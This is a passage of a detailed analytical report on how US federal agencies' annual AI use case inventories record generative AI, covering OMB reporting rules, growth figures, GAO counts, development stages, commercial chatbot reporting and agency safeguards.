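# Generative AI in US federal agencies: what the AI use case inventories show

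## What the inventories record and how the form has changed

US federal agencies must publish an AI use case inventory every year, listing the ways they use artificial intelligence. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets the reporting rules, has combined the agencies' lists into a government-wide consolidated inventory for 2023, 2024 and 2025. These consolidated inventories are the main public source on how civilian agencies use generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, code, images or other content in response to prompts, as chatbots built on large language models do.

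Each entry in an agency's inventory covers one use case, which OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) defines as a "specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to advance an agency's mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. OMB's broad definition of AI explicitly includes generative AI and covers even the simplest systems, but excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. A tool counts whether the agency built it, bought it or received it as a feature inside other software, and an agency in doubt should report.

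### Where the duty comes from

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress, traces the history of the inventories in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, required agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI that were unclassified and nonsensitive. Two years later, Congress put the requirement into law with the Advancing American AI Act, under which agencies must keep an inventory, share it with one another and make it public.

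The White House sets the detailed rules, which have changed with the president. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 led to OMB memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024, which governed the 2024 inventory and required extra safeguards for riskier uses. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21 in April, but the yearly inventory continued. OMB had put its earlier instructions online, but *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*, an article on the government technology news site FedScoop, noted that the 2025 guidance was not public. FedScoop had to obtain a copy.

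### What agencies leave out

The largest gap in the inventories is the Department of Defense. In 2024 it had to report only aggregate figures on its AI uses, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts it from filing an inventory. The intelligence agencies are also exempt, as is any agency's AI that forms part of a national security system. Civilian agencies may withhold sensitive entries from the public where disclosure would conflict with law or government-wide policy, but OMB does not accept embarrassment as a reason, or the fact alone that the public never sees the tool. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the inventories also do not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort the administration launched in early 2025.

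The research exemption has changed the totals most. For 2024, OMB excluded research and development unless the AI was influencing decisions about individuals or had an approved agreement to move into agency operations. For 2025, it excluded basic and applied research but told agencies to list research meant to develop a particular AI application for their own use. NASA's inventory went from 18 entries to 425. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren said that the agency's strategy and actual use had not changed much. NASA had started to report research uses that it previously left out. Officials at NASA and the Department of Energy told GAO that a clarified definition of research had instead lowered their totals in 2024.

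### The totals, and two growth rates for one year

The consolidated inventory for 2023 has 710 entries. Two totals are still cited for 2024. The file the White House first released in December 2024 had 1,757 entries from 37 agencies, FedScoop reported at the time. Several agencies had missed the deadline, and OMB added late submissions. By January 23, 2025, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 2,133 entries from 41 agencies. The 2025 file, which OMB published in April 2026 after a government shutdown delayed the round, has 3,611 entries.

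Sources therefore give two growth rates for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105%, from the early total of 1,757 for 2024 to 3,611. Brookings gives 69% and FedScoop "nearly 70%", both measured from 2,133. The lower figure is better because it compares two completed inventories, while the higher one counts as growth 376 entries that belong to 2024 but arrived late.

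Even 69% overstates the growth in use. With NASA removed from both years, the total rises from 2,115 to 3,186, or about 51%. Brookings attributes the overall growth partly to clearer OMB guidance and partly to real expansion, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

The total also includes tools that agencies are still planning or buying and tools they have stopped using, so it is not a count of AI in operation. About 9% of the 2025 entries are retired uses, according to FedScoop. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the entries with a stated development stage were pilots or had not yet reached deployment.

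### Errors and omissions

Agencies write their own entries, and the early ones were poor. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) examined the fiscal 2022 inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Three reported no AI. Of the other 20, five gave complete information for every use and 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some omitted required items, such as how far a project had progressed. Two listed uses they later decided were not AI.

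The 20 agencies in that audit reported about 1,200 uses, about 200 of them in operation. The consolidated file for the following year has only 710 entries. GAO worked from the agencies' inventories and supporting data, so the two counts may not include the same uses, but a drop that large is a good reason not to treat the totals as a measure of how much AI the government uses.

GAO told all 15 agencies to fix their inventories. By August 2024, the date of the latest status note in its public list of recommendations, GAO had closed only four of the audit's 35 recommendations and none of the 15 about inventories. That count may overstate the problem, because agencies had yet to file that year's much longer form and the notes don't cover the two latest rounds. The notes do record some mundane lapses. The Department of Homeland Security sent in its 2023 inventory, but GAO still found gaps. The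 Department of Transportation had followed the previous year's instructions. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory but did not give GAO a copy.

More recent checks found both improvements and gaps. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, compared the three consolidated files and found fewer blanks in required fields. Blanks in the field for who developed a system fell from about one in five in 2024 to under 3% in 2025. But GAO's March 2026 report on the Internal Revenue Service, *Artificial Intelligence*, found that the agency's inventory omitted some uses. The Small Business Administration published no inventory for 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. It published its first, which listed seven uses, in March 2026.

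### The changing form, and the search for generative AI

OMB has redesigned the form each year. Das and colleagues counted the fields (the columns in each public file) and traced which questions carried over from one year to the next.

| Round | Entries | Fields | How agencies reported the AI technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 10 | In their own words |
| 2024 | 1,757, later 2,133 | 62 | No question |
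| 2025 | 3,611 | 36 | Choice from a fixed list that includes generative AI |

The 2023 inventory form had ten fields, which covered little more than a use case's title, the office responsible, a summary, the technique, the project's stage and a link to source code. In 2024 OMB added questions on contracts, data, privacy and computing resources, and a long set of risk questions for uses that could affect people's rights or safety. It cut many of these questions in 2025.

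The technique question matters most for finding generative AI, and it has had a different form in every round. In 2023 it was a free-text field where agencies could write answers such as "convolutional neural network" or "regression", and only 44.4% of entries named any technique. A search of the 2023 file for "generative" or "language model" will miss every chatbot whose owner left the field blank or described the tool in other terms.

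In 2024, OMB did not ask agencies which AI technique each use case relied on, so an analyst has to infer it from the agency's description of the tool's purpose and outputs. For its count of generative AI use cases at 11 agencies, GAO also confirmed with each agency which entries qualified.

In 2025 agencies chose a technique from a list that includes classical machine learning, natural language processing, computer vision, generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out multistep tasks with some independence). The share of entries with a technique rose to 99.3%. This makes the 2025 file by far the easiest to search, but its categories overlap. OMB's 2025 instructions mark the field as multiple choice and reserve "select all that apply" for other fields, so an agency apparently picks one label per entry. An agency could reasonably label a tool that summarizes public comments with a large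 language model as either generative AI or natural language processing. Any comparison of generative AI between 2024 and 2025 therefore compares an analyst's reading of free text in 2024 with labels that agencies chose in 2025.

Tracking a single tool from year to year is even harder, because the 2024 public file has no identification numbers and 704 entries in the 2025 file lack them. Das and colleagues had to match entries by title and description, checking doubtful pairs by hand. They linked 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025, which left 2,279 entries in the 2025 file unmatched. Some of these are new, while others are old uses that an agency renamed, merged or split, so Das and colleagues do not treat a missing match as proof of a new use.

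### Stages of development

Every round records a stage of development, which is where a use stands between idea and retirement. Agencies described the stage in their own words in 2023. For 2024 they had five options, which GAO sets out:

- **Initiated:** someone has expressed a need, and the agency has documented the purpose and main requirements.
- **Acquisition or development:** the agency has picked the use for development or is building it.
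- **Implementation and assessment:** the system is going through functional and security testing.
- **Operation and maintenance:** the use is part of agency operations, and the agency monitors its performance.
- **Retired:** the agency has ended the use or is ending it.

The 2025 form lists four stages of AI use. Pre-deployment uses are in development or acquisition, pilots are limited deployments, deployed uses are in operation, and retired uses are those the agency listed the year before and has since discontinued.

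Das and colleagues match the two sets by merging the first two stages of 2024 into pre-deployment and treating implementation and assessment as equivalent to a pilot. The match is sensible but loose, because a system in security testing may have no users outside the technical team, whereas a pilot normally has some. "Deployed" is also loose, since OMB counts a use as operational if the agency is actively authorizing *or* using it. A chatbot that staff are allowed to use but rarely do would qualify.

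### One coding assistant in three forms

If an agency had listed GitHub Copilot, a commercial assistant that suggests code to programmers, in 2023, the entry would have had a title, a short summary and a space for the technique. The agency would have described the technique in its own words, perhaps as "large language model", or perhaps left the space blank.

The Department of Commerce's 2024 inventory lists "GitHub Copilot for Code Modernization". The form did not ask which AI technique a use relied on, so only the product's name identifies the entry as generative AI. An entry called "developer productivity tool" would have been easy to miss. OMB also asked that year whether a use was one of a set of common commercial AI products, and uses built solely from a listed product could skip some later questions. Because Commerce left that answer blank, Das and colleagues could not tell whether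 it had to state if the tool handled personal information.

In 2025, an agency could report a coding assistant in two ways. It could write an individual entry, label it generative AI and name the vendor. Or it could use the commercial product file, a separate list in which agencies say whether they use off-the-shelf AI for each of 20 common tasks, including "Generating code using AI". A yes in that file covers the whole agency and does not describe any particular use. Only a use that the agency judges high-impact (a principal basis for decisions with significant effects) must still have its own entry. A coding assistant could therefore drop out of the count of individual entries in the same year that it became available to every programmer in a department.

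Entries also vary in scale. None of the three forms has a field for the number of users or how often they use the tool, so a trial with a dozen staff and a chatbot open to an entire department each count as one entry. A tool used by several bureaus may appear as one entry or several. The 2025 form lets an agency select multiple bureaus on a single entry, but the Department of Justice has listed the records-search product Thomson Reuters CLEAR twice, once for the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives and once for the US National Central Bureau, its liaison office with Interpol.

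## Growth from 2023 to 2024 and the agencies that led

GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 32 generative AI use cases at 11 agencies in the 2023 consolidated inventory and 282 in the 2024 one, a nearly ninefold increase. Total AI use cases at those agencies nearly doubled over the same year, from 571 to 1,110. The generative share rose from about 6% to 25%, and generative uses made up 250 of the net 539 use cases added.

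### How GAO counted

Because the 2024 form had no question about technique, GAO read the names and summaries of the entries and listed every one that might involve generative AI. It then asked each agency to check the list and made corrections. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) did not reply in time, so its figures are based only on GAO's reading of the entries.

GAO chose 12 agencies that had publicly reported generative AI in 2023 or 2024, but its count covers only 11 because the Department of Defense files no public inventory. These 11 agencies filed just over half of the 2,133 entries in OMB's final 2024 file. Agencies outside the study include the Department of Justice (240 entries), the US Agency for International Development (137) and the Department of Agriculture (89). The count of 282 is therefore a minimum for the whole government. Because GAO chose agencies that had generative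 AI, their growth cannot show how fast it spread elsewhere.

| Agency | Generative AI, 2023 | Generative AI, 2024 | All AI, 2023 | All AI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 7 | 116 | 157 | 271 |
| Homeland Security | 5 | 36 | 41 | 183 |
| Veterans Affairs | 1 | 27 | 40 | 229 |
| Energy | 16 | 26 | 178 | 79 |
| Interior | 0 | 26 | 38 | 180 |
| State | 1 | 18 | 31 | 51 |
| Commerce | 1 | 17 | 49 | 57 |
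| National Science Foundation | 0 | 12 | 0 | 16 |
| General Services Administration | 0 | 2 | 0 | 24 |
| Office of Personnel Management | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| NASA | 1 | 0 | 33 | 18 |
| **Total** | **32** | **282** | **571** | **1,110** |

### Energy first, then Health and Human Services

The Department of Energy led in 2023 with 16 of the 32 generative uses. It added ten more in 2024 but fell to a tie for fourth place with the Department of the Interior. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) went from seven uses to 116, far ahead of Homeland Security, which had 36.

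HHS accounted for 109 of the 250 added generative uses. The other ten agencies together went from 25 to 166, more than a sixfold rise, and only NASA reported fewer than the year before. Almost all of HHS's growth was generative, since its other AI uses rose only from 150 to 155. VA, by contrast, added 189 entries, of which only 26 were generative.

Some of HHS's lead comes from the way it splits its entries. Government Executive's *HHS’ 2024 AI use case inventory shows move toward internal chatbots* (2025) found more than two dozen chatbot entries, up from seven in 2023. Seven of the 2024 entries describe one tool, ChatCDC, an internal chatbot at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Five of these each cover one task: editing, data extraction, brainstorming, software development or summarization. The other two are for staff who want to use the chatbot on their own data. The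 pilot projects that tested ChatCDC also have entries, according to *ChatCDC*, HHS's page on the summarization use. HHS (2024) lists everyday office software in similar detail, including autocorrect in Microsoft Word.

Homeland Security did the reverse. Eric Hysen, its chief AI officer at the time, wrote in a blog post, *AI at DHS* (Hysen, 2024), that the department had merged very similar uses to avoid flooding the inventory. A single entry covers its employees' day-to-day use of commercial generative AI products. If ChatCDC counted once, HHS would still have about three times as many generative uses as Homeland Security, so HHS still appears to rank first. The size of the gap is less informative because the two departments counted differently.

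### What the tools were for

GAO found that 171 of the 282 generative uses (61%) were in the internal support category, which covers tasks such as improving written communications, finding information, summarizing reports and tracking the status of programs. Another 41 (15%) supported government services, 26 (9%) supported health and medicine, and seven were in law and justice.

Generative AI use cases were more likely to support internal work than federal AI use cases overall. Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, reported in *AI in Action* (2025) that internal support made up roughly 46% of all AI use cases in the early 2024 file. Health and medicine made up about 13% of that file, a larger share than among the generative uses.

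One typical internal tool is a coding assistant at Customs and Border Protection, part of Homeland Security, meant to help developers write software faster. Another is AskOEDI, a chatbot for the Energy Department's Open Energy Data Initiative, which gives the public access to thousands of energy datasets. Open Energy Data Initiative's *AskOEDI* (2024), a set of slides from October, introduced the chatbot as a new research assistant. Users can ask it what equipment or assumptions lie behind a dataset, or whether the data would suit a given field of research, instead of searching through documentation.

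Summarization was one of the most common purposes. HHS published the full entry for one example, ChatCDC, which is available to all CDC staff and uses OpenAI's language models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Staff can give it a meeting transcript or a research article and get a summary without uploading the document to an outside company's chatbot. CDC proposed the use in October 2023, began development in November and put it into operation in February 2024. The entry's description of the summaries ends with a sentence about checking computer code, probably copied in haste from ChatCDC's software development entry.

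GAO's examples outside internal support are more specialized. Citizenship and Immigration Services, also part of Homeland Security, was developing a system to translate many types of documents. The National Institutes of Health was working on a tool to tag still images so that staff at the National Library of Medicine could find them more easily. VA was developing a tool to analyze medical images and draft summary diagnostic reports. A CDC project on polio containment would search publications for evidence of the virus in places experts had thought were free of it.

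### How many were running

By GAO's count, the 282 generative uses were at these stages in 2024:

| Stage of development | Share | Generative AI use cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initiated | 30% | 84 |
| Acquisition or development | 27% | 75 |
| Implementation and assessment | 16% | 46 |
| Operation and maintenance | 24% | 69 |
| Retired | 3% | 8 |

More than half of the entries, 159 of 282, had not reached testing, and 69 (24%) were in operation. By comparison, 104 of the 271 AI uses of every kind at HHS (38%) were in operation, according to *Three Quick Points about the 2024 HHS AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), a post by ASTP, the HHS technology policy office that compiles the department's list.

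The ninefold increase was in the number of entries, so it is wrong to say that the use of generative AI increased ninefold. Nextgov/FCW's *Agency AI use doubled in 2024, GAO finds* made that claim and described all 229 of VA's AI entries as "in operation". Officials were often no more careful. Martorana wrote that agencies had "more than doubled their AI use", and GAO put its own figures under the heading "Generative AI Use is Escalating Rapidly".

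Even GAO's examples can sound more finished than they were. The body of GAO's report says HHS had "developed" the polio project, but the summary says only that HHS had initiated it. HHS (2024) lists the project as "Initiated", under the title "Evaluating Generative AI for polio containment."

GAO did not break down the 2023 uses by stage, so the exact growth in the number of working tools is unknown. But at most 32 of the generative uses listed in 2023 could have been in operation, so the 69 in operation a year later were at least twice as many. The true increase was probably larger, since some of those 32 must have been plans or pilots.

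### Testing the comparison

GAO counted 79 AI uses at Energy in 2024, down from 178 in 2023, and 18 at NASA, down from 33. Both agencies attributed the drop to the clarified research definition. Energy had similarly credited clearer White House guidance for the growth of its 2023 list, which had roughly 180 uses and was four times longer than the previous one, according to FedScoop's *Increase in Energy’s reported AI uses reflects ‘enhanced’ guidance from White House*. Many of those uses dated back several years.

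The research rule does not explain the growth in generative AI. With Energy and NASA removed from both years, generative uses rise even more steeply, from 15 to 256, and their share of all AI uses in 2024 stays at 25%. The rule does distort generative AI's share of the net increase in all AI uses, because Energy listed 109 fewer non-generative uses in 2024, which made that increase smaller. Among the nine agencies other than Energy and NASA, generative uses made up 241 of the 653 added entries, or 37%, rather than 46%.

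The quality of the entries is a second problem. GAO found duplicates and empty fields in the inventories. Its 2023 audit had told nine of the 11 agencies to fix their lists, and all nine recommendations were still open in July 2025. GAO still judged the data reliable enough for a general overview of how many AI and generative AI uses agencies reported, with some details about them. That seems right for the overall trend. If a quarter of the 2024 generative entries were duplicates, the remaining 211 or so would still be more than six times the 2023 figure. The data are less suited to ranking agencies a few entries apart, such as VA with 27 and Energy and Interior with 26 each.

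The 2023 baseline is also uncertain. GAO reports 157 AI uses at HHS that year, while ASTP reports 163. The gap is much wider for Homeland Security, where GAO reports 41 and Hysen reports 67. The 2023 file could likewise be missing generative uses, which were easier to overlook in that year's short form. Agencies did check GAO's findings, but it is easier to spot a wrong entry than to notice a missing one.

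Some of the growth in the overall totals certainly came from new reporting. Hysen wrote that during 2024 Homeland Security reviewed all its AI uses, searched for ones it had never listed, and disclosed at least some information about sensitive ones it had previously withheld. It also found that earlier inventories had included ideas nobody carried out and technologies that were not AI. Hysen counted 158 active uses in 2024, while the consolidated file lists 183, probably because the department kept old entries on its public list for transparency.

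Late reporting probably explains less of the growth in generative AI. Chatbots built on large language models became widely available to the public only in late 2022, so agencies had few older tools to discover. ChatCDC, for example, was new, having gone into operation in February 2024. The 2024 form asked when each use began and when it entered operation. An analyst could use those dates to check the other entries, but GAO's count does not use them to separate new tools from newly reported ones.

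### What slowed agencies down

GAO also asked officials at all 12 agencies, including Defense, what made generative AI hard to adopt. Officials at ten agencies said existing federal policy, such as rules on cybersecurity, data privacy and buying technology, might not account for generative AI or could hinder its adoption. VA officials said privacy policy can stop them from sharing information with other agencies, which makes it harder to work together on the risks.

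Over half of the agencies mainly buy generative AI rather than build it, and some have had to wait for security approval. The General Services Administration, NASA and VA reported delays while commercial products, including cloud services, went through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, the government's standard security authorization for cloud services. GAO noted that the wait can be longer when a vendor does not know the federal rules. CDC avoided some of this work by building ChatCDC on a data platform it already had, and the HHS entry lists an existing authority to operate, the formal security approval for a government system.

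Eight agencies also told GAO they had trouble getting the technical resources they needed, and seven lacked funding. Defense and NASA said they could do more advanced research with better access to computing. Commerce had to weigh generative AI against other technology upgrades. Six agencies struggled to hire or train people with the right skills, partly because private companies wanted the same people.

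Officials at five agencies said that generative AI can produce biased or false output, and Defense and NASA officials said that some users trust the results too much. Defense officials also worried that a model could combine pieces of unclassified information into something classified. Six agencies had trouble keeping their rules on acceptable use up to date.

The agencies that named the most obstacles were not the ones with the most generative AI. NASA, which reported no generative uses in 2024, appears in seven of the eight groups of problems that GAO identified. HHS appears in only one, as one of four agencies that said the technology changes too quickly for policy to keep up. HHS did not necessarily have an easier time, because GAO recorded which problems officials raised, not how serious they were. GAO also did not test whether any of these obstacles explained why so many projects were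 still at an early stage.

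## The 2025 inventory and the spread of commercial chatbots

GAO's count of generative AI use cases ends with the 2024 inventory, and the main analyses of the 2025 inventory do not report how many entries agencies labeled as generative AI. Brookings breaks down the total number of entries by agency size and purpose, while Das and colleagues give each technique's share within a topic. One can still work out a minimum of about 420 generative AI entries.

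Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, sorted the federal entries by technology, by purpose and by whether the agency bought or built the tool. Only 1,140 of the 3,611 entries had enough information for all three. Of those, 36.9%, or about 420, are labeled generative AI. The true number is higher, because this count omits entries that lacked any of the three details. But applying 36.9% to all 3,611 entries would give a misleading total, because agencies had to report who developed a tool only once it reached the pilot stage, so the sorted entries leave out many early projects. Castellacci also excluded entries labeled as natural language processing or agentic AI, which raises the generative share of the rest.

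Generative AI is most common in office work. According to Das and colleagues, it accounts for 58.2% of information technology entries and 57.8% of human resources entries. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of OMB's file, counts 394 information technology entries, so roughly 230 are generative. Human resources is not among the tally's 12 largest topics, the smallest of which has 53 entries, so it has at most about 30 generative entries. Science is the largest topic, and classical machine learning accounts for 70.2% of its entries.

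Castellacci's figures are consistent with this. About 85% of the generative entries are in topics that the study classifies under efficiency, such as administration, information technology, law enforcement and health. About 9% are in topics that involve serving the public, and 6% are in research.

None of these figures can be used to extend GAO's series, because in 2025 agencies chose the labels themselves and the file covers 41 agencies rather than GAO's 11. The difference between GAO's 282 and the minimum of 420 is therefore not a reliable measure of growth. The 2025 labels probably also exclude some tools that GAO would have counted, such as chatbots that agencies filed under natural language processing or agentic AI. Many commercial chatbots may have no individual entry, because agencies could report them in the separate commercial product file.

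### How the commercial product file works

In its 2025 instructions, OMB called it "impracticable" to require a separate report on every use of off-the-shelf AI, now that so much office software includes it. Because the law does not let agencies leave these uses out entirely, OMB created the commercial product file as a compromise. The Federal Reserve Board's *AI Use Case Inventory* page reflects the change, with one list for 2024 and two for 2025.

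The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), a small agency that decides disputes over workplace safety citations, is a simple example. Its file has a row for each of the 20 tasks, with examples of commercial products that can do it. In each row, the agency answers yes or no, names any product it uses and estimates the number of licenses or users. OSHRC answered yes to five tasks. The table shows those five and three of the 15 to which it answered no.

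| Task | AI used? | Product | Licenses or users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing images, videos or other public affairs materials | Yes | Microsoft 365 apps | 1–100 |
| Improving written communications | Yes | Microsoft 365 apps | 1–100 |
| Using AI-assisted tools in word processors | Yes | Microsoft 365 apps | 1–100 |
| Managing security controls for information systems | Yes | Microsoft Defender, CrowdStrike Falcon | 1–100 |
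| Finding and booking travel | Yes | SAP Concur | 1–100 |
| Generating first drafts | No | | |
| Summarizing a lengthy report | No | | |
| Generating code | No | | |

The last column improves on the individual entries, which do not show how many people have a tool. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* page also links to a file with estimated license counts. But a band of 1 to 100 could mean anywhere from one person to a hundred, and people with a license may not use the product.

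A yes in this file can also refer to AI that isn't generative. The 20 tasks include planning travel routes and unlocking a phone with facial recognition. Even OSHRC's yes for word processors probably refers to built-in features such as grammar suggestions, since the agency answered no to drafting and summarizing.

The new file omits most of the detail the public used to get about the most common tools. Das and colleagues found that 37 of the 45 agencies in the file named Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software. The file does not show what information employees put into Copilot, what they use its output for or who checks that output. In 2024, agencies could also skip questions about some commercial uses, but each entry still described the purpose and output of the particular use.

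### How far chatbots have spread

The commercial file seems to show a steep rise in summarization. Das and colleagues found that 39 of 45 agencies (86.7%) reported using commercial AI to summarize long reports in 2025, up from 16 of 41 (39.0%) in 2024.

Das and colleagues think the rise comes partly from wider adoption and partly from the new format, but they do not estimate how much each contributed. The format alone could explain most of it. In 2024, an agency counted only if someone wrote an entry for a summarization tool and matched it to that task on a list of 19, whereas in 2025 it only had to answer yes once. Agencies sometimes left the 2024 task question blank, as Commerce did for GitHub Copilot. An agency whose staff already summarized reports with a chatbot could easily have gone uncounted that year.

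The share of agencies reporting each task also rose for all 14 tasks that appear in both years. An easier form would produce this pattern, although a general-purpose chatbot could also raise several of the shares at once. The 2025 figure for summarization is probably a fair guide to how many agencies had a tool for it, while the 2024 figure is probably too low. Neither figure measures how many employees were involved, because a small agency such as OSHRC counts as much as Veterans Affairs.

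At a conference in April 2026, Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the 24 major departments and agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had reported deploying "at least one major AI chatbot" to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, according to FedScoop. The examples given were ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini.

If Ueland's figure is right, a large part of the federal workforce has access to chatbots. But the figure is hard to reconcile with the size of the agencies. Brookings counts only 13 agencies in the 2025 inventory with more than 15,000 employees. Even with the Department of Defense added, at least five agencies with fewer than 15,000 employees would need to have given a chatbot to at least two thirds of their staff. That is possible, and the figure may include contractors. It also measures access to chatbots rather than use.

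### New use and new reporting

NASA's inventory grew from 18 entries to 425, an increase the agency attributes to newly reported research. The increase probably has little to do with chatbots, since NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI systems remain in research or discovery phases. It matters more for comparisons of all AI, because it made science the most common topic in the whole inventory.

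The Department of Energy's total, which had dropped in 2024 after the research definition changed, rose from 79 to 340 in 2025. NASA and Energy account for 668 of the 1,478 entries added in 2025, or about 45%. Excluding both agencies, the government-wide total rose by about 40%, compared with 69% with them included. Some of that 40% must be new use, but the totals cannot show how much. Nine agencies reported uses for the first time in 2025, according to Brookings, and a first report can include tools that an agency has had for years.

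Agencies also differ on what to include. Federal employees told Brookings that some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R and Stata as AI uses, occasionally more than once, while others did not list them.

NASA's change in reporting also affects one of Brookings' main findings, that large agencies are pulling ahead. Large agencies reported an average of 211 uses each in 2025, compared with 48 at midsize agencies and five at small ones (fewer than 1,000 employees). A year earlier, the averages were 114, 32 and four. The average grew by 85% at large agencies and 50% at midsize ones. Excluding NASA from both years, the large-agency average rises from about 122 to 193, or 58%. Large agencies still list far more uses, but NASA accounts for most of the difference in growth rates between large and midsize agencies.

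The 11 small agencies in the inventory filed only 60 entries in total, but their staff may still have AI tools. Small agencies may rely mostly on commercial software, which they can report in a separate file. Since 45 agencies appear in that commercial file and 41 in the main one, at least four apparently reported commercial AI without listing any individual uses.

### What became of the 2024 projects

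More than half of the generative uses that GAO counted in 2024 had not reached testing. Whether such projects later went into operation matters more than how many new entries agencies filed. The best evidence comes from Das and colleagues, who traced 1,332 uses from the 2024 inventory to the 2025 one. Their figures cover all kinds of AI and do not report generative AI separately.

| Stage in 2024 | Uses traced | Deployed in 2025 | Retired in 2025 | Pilot in 2025 | Pre-deployment in 2025 | Unclear in 2025 |
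|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 543 | 75 | 128 | 51 | 269 | 20 |
| Pilot | 171 | 51 | 29 | 62 | 21 | 8 |
| Deployed | 584 | 450 | 80 | 5 | 16 | 33 |

The other 34 uses were already retired in 2024 or had no clear stage that year.

Of the 543 projects in pre-deployment in 2024, agencies had deployed 75 (14%) and retired 128 (24%) a year later. About half were still in pre-deployment. Agencies deployed a larger share of pilots (30%) and retired a smaller share (17%). Most of the 584 uses already in operation remained so, and agencies retired 80.

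The actual number of retirements may be higher, because another 801 entries from 2024 have no match in the 2025 file. Agencies renamed or merged some of them, but may have dropped others without recording that the use had ended. OMB told agencies to list a discontinued use as retired for one more year, but also let them remove entries that no longer met the reporting criteria.

If the 159 generative projects that had not reached testing in 2024 followed the same pattern, about 22 would have been in operation by the next inventory and nearly 40 would have ended. These figures are only illustrative, because agencies can deploy a commercial chatbot faster than a model they have to build, and they may have moved some chatbots from the main inventory to the commercial file.

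### Tools and vendors

The generative tools in the 2025 inventory include both commercial products and systems that agencies built. Castellacci's federal examples of standard bought technology include GitHub Copilot, a helpline bot for the public and Claude Enterprise, the business version of Anthropic's chatbot. The Securities and Exchange Commission built an internal assistant, and the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry built a toxicology chatbot. Castellacci classes both as systems that an agency developed although it could have bought something similar, and suggests that rules on security and data control may push public agencies to build their own.

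Outside companies play a larger part in deployed AI tools than in those not yet deployed. Brookings found that contractors had a role in 72% of fully deployed uses for which there was information on who developed them. For projects not yet deployed, in-house and contracted work were about equal. Brookings suggests that agencies may be getting better at building their own tools, or that they may be able to build prototypes but need vendors to put them into wide use.

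Microsoft is the most prominent vendor. Government Executive found 102 individual entries that use a version of Copilot, under 3% of the inventory, but more than 80% of the agencies in the commercial file named it. Anyone who searched only the main inventory would greatly underestimate how widely agencies have adopted Copilot.

Claude appeared 25 times, mostly in entries from the State Department and HHS. Those entries may already be out of date. Government Executive reported that by April 2026 the Trump administration had ordered agencies to end their contracts with Anthropic and stop using its software, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Brookings describes as a first for a US company.

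Agencies filed their 2025 inventories too early to show how they carried out the order. The next inventory should list any discontinued Claude uses as retired, but an agency that replaced Claude with another company's model might keep the same entry and change the vendor's name.

The General Services Administration has been making commercial AI easier to obtain. Under its OneGov strategy, it arranges software pricing centrally so that agencies don't each have to negotiate the same contract. Agencies can also experiment with AI on a shared platform called USAi. Brookings sees the most benefit for agencies without the staff to develop their own tools. Central purchasing may also make the inventories a less accurate guide to how many employees have access to AI, since an agency can give a chatbot to thousands of people and report it with a few yes answers in the commercial file.

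### Looking for AI-written text

To look for actual use, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran public government documents through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. Their US sample had 1,051 documents from four sources. They used documents from 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, as a baseline for those from 2024 to April 2026.

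On average, Pangram flagged almost none of the text from 2021 as AI-written and about 5% of the text from 2026, though the 95% confidence interval for 2026 is wide, at 1% to 11%. The increase came entirely from two military sources. In 2026 the average was 10% in *Military Review*, an Army journal, and 8% in news from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, though the interval for the agency's news extends down to zero. Pangram found no sign of AI-written text in the two civilian sources, which were news from the White House science office and documents mentioning AI from the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.

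These results barely overlap with the inventories, because the Department of Defense does not file one. Civilian employees may also use their chatbots in ways that do not show up in these results. Code, meeting summaries and internal emails rarely appear in public documents, and an official who used a chatbot to find information might write the final text without it.

The sample is also small, with 139 US documents from 2026, including only five from the White House science office, and each source counts equally in the average. Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge that detection programs are brittle and that people can evade them. Pangram helped fund the study. Usage logs would be much better evidence, but Atkinson and O'Bryan point out that outsiders often cannot get them.

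## What agencies said about safeguards

Most federal safeguards for chatbots are agency-wide staff rules rather than checks on individual tools. GAO asked 12 agencies about these rules for its July 2025 report. All but the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had specific guidelines on the appropriate use of generative AI. All 12 restricted its use in some way and trained staff to protect federal information while using it.

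The restrictions mostly concern what employees may type into a chatbot. Homeland Security and the General Services Administration allowed only public information in commercial tools, which keeps out personal, sensitive and classified data. Veterans Affairs barred staff from using its sensitive data with public chatbots on the web. The Department of Energy also addressed the tools' output in a reference guide that covers false outputs, misinterpretations, deepfakes and intellectual property infringement. Defense, Interior and the National Science Foundation said they managed the risks of generative AI under the same policies as other AI. GAO reported the agencies' rules but did not report whether employees followed them.

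### The policies that followed M-25-21

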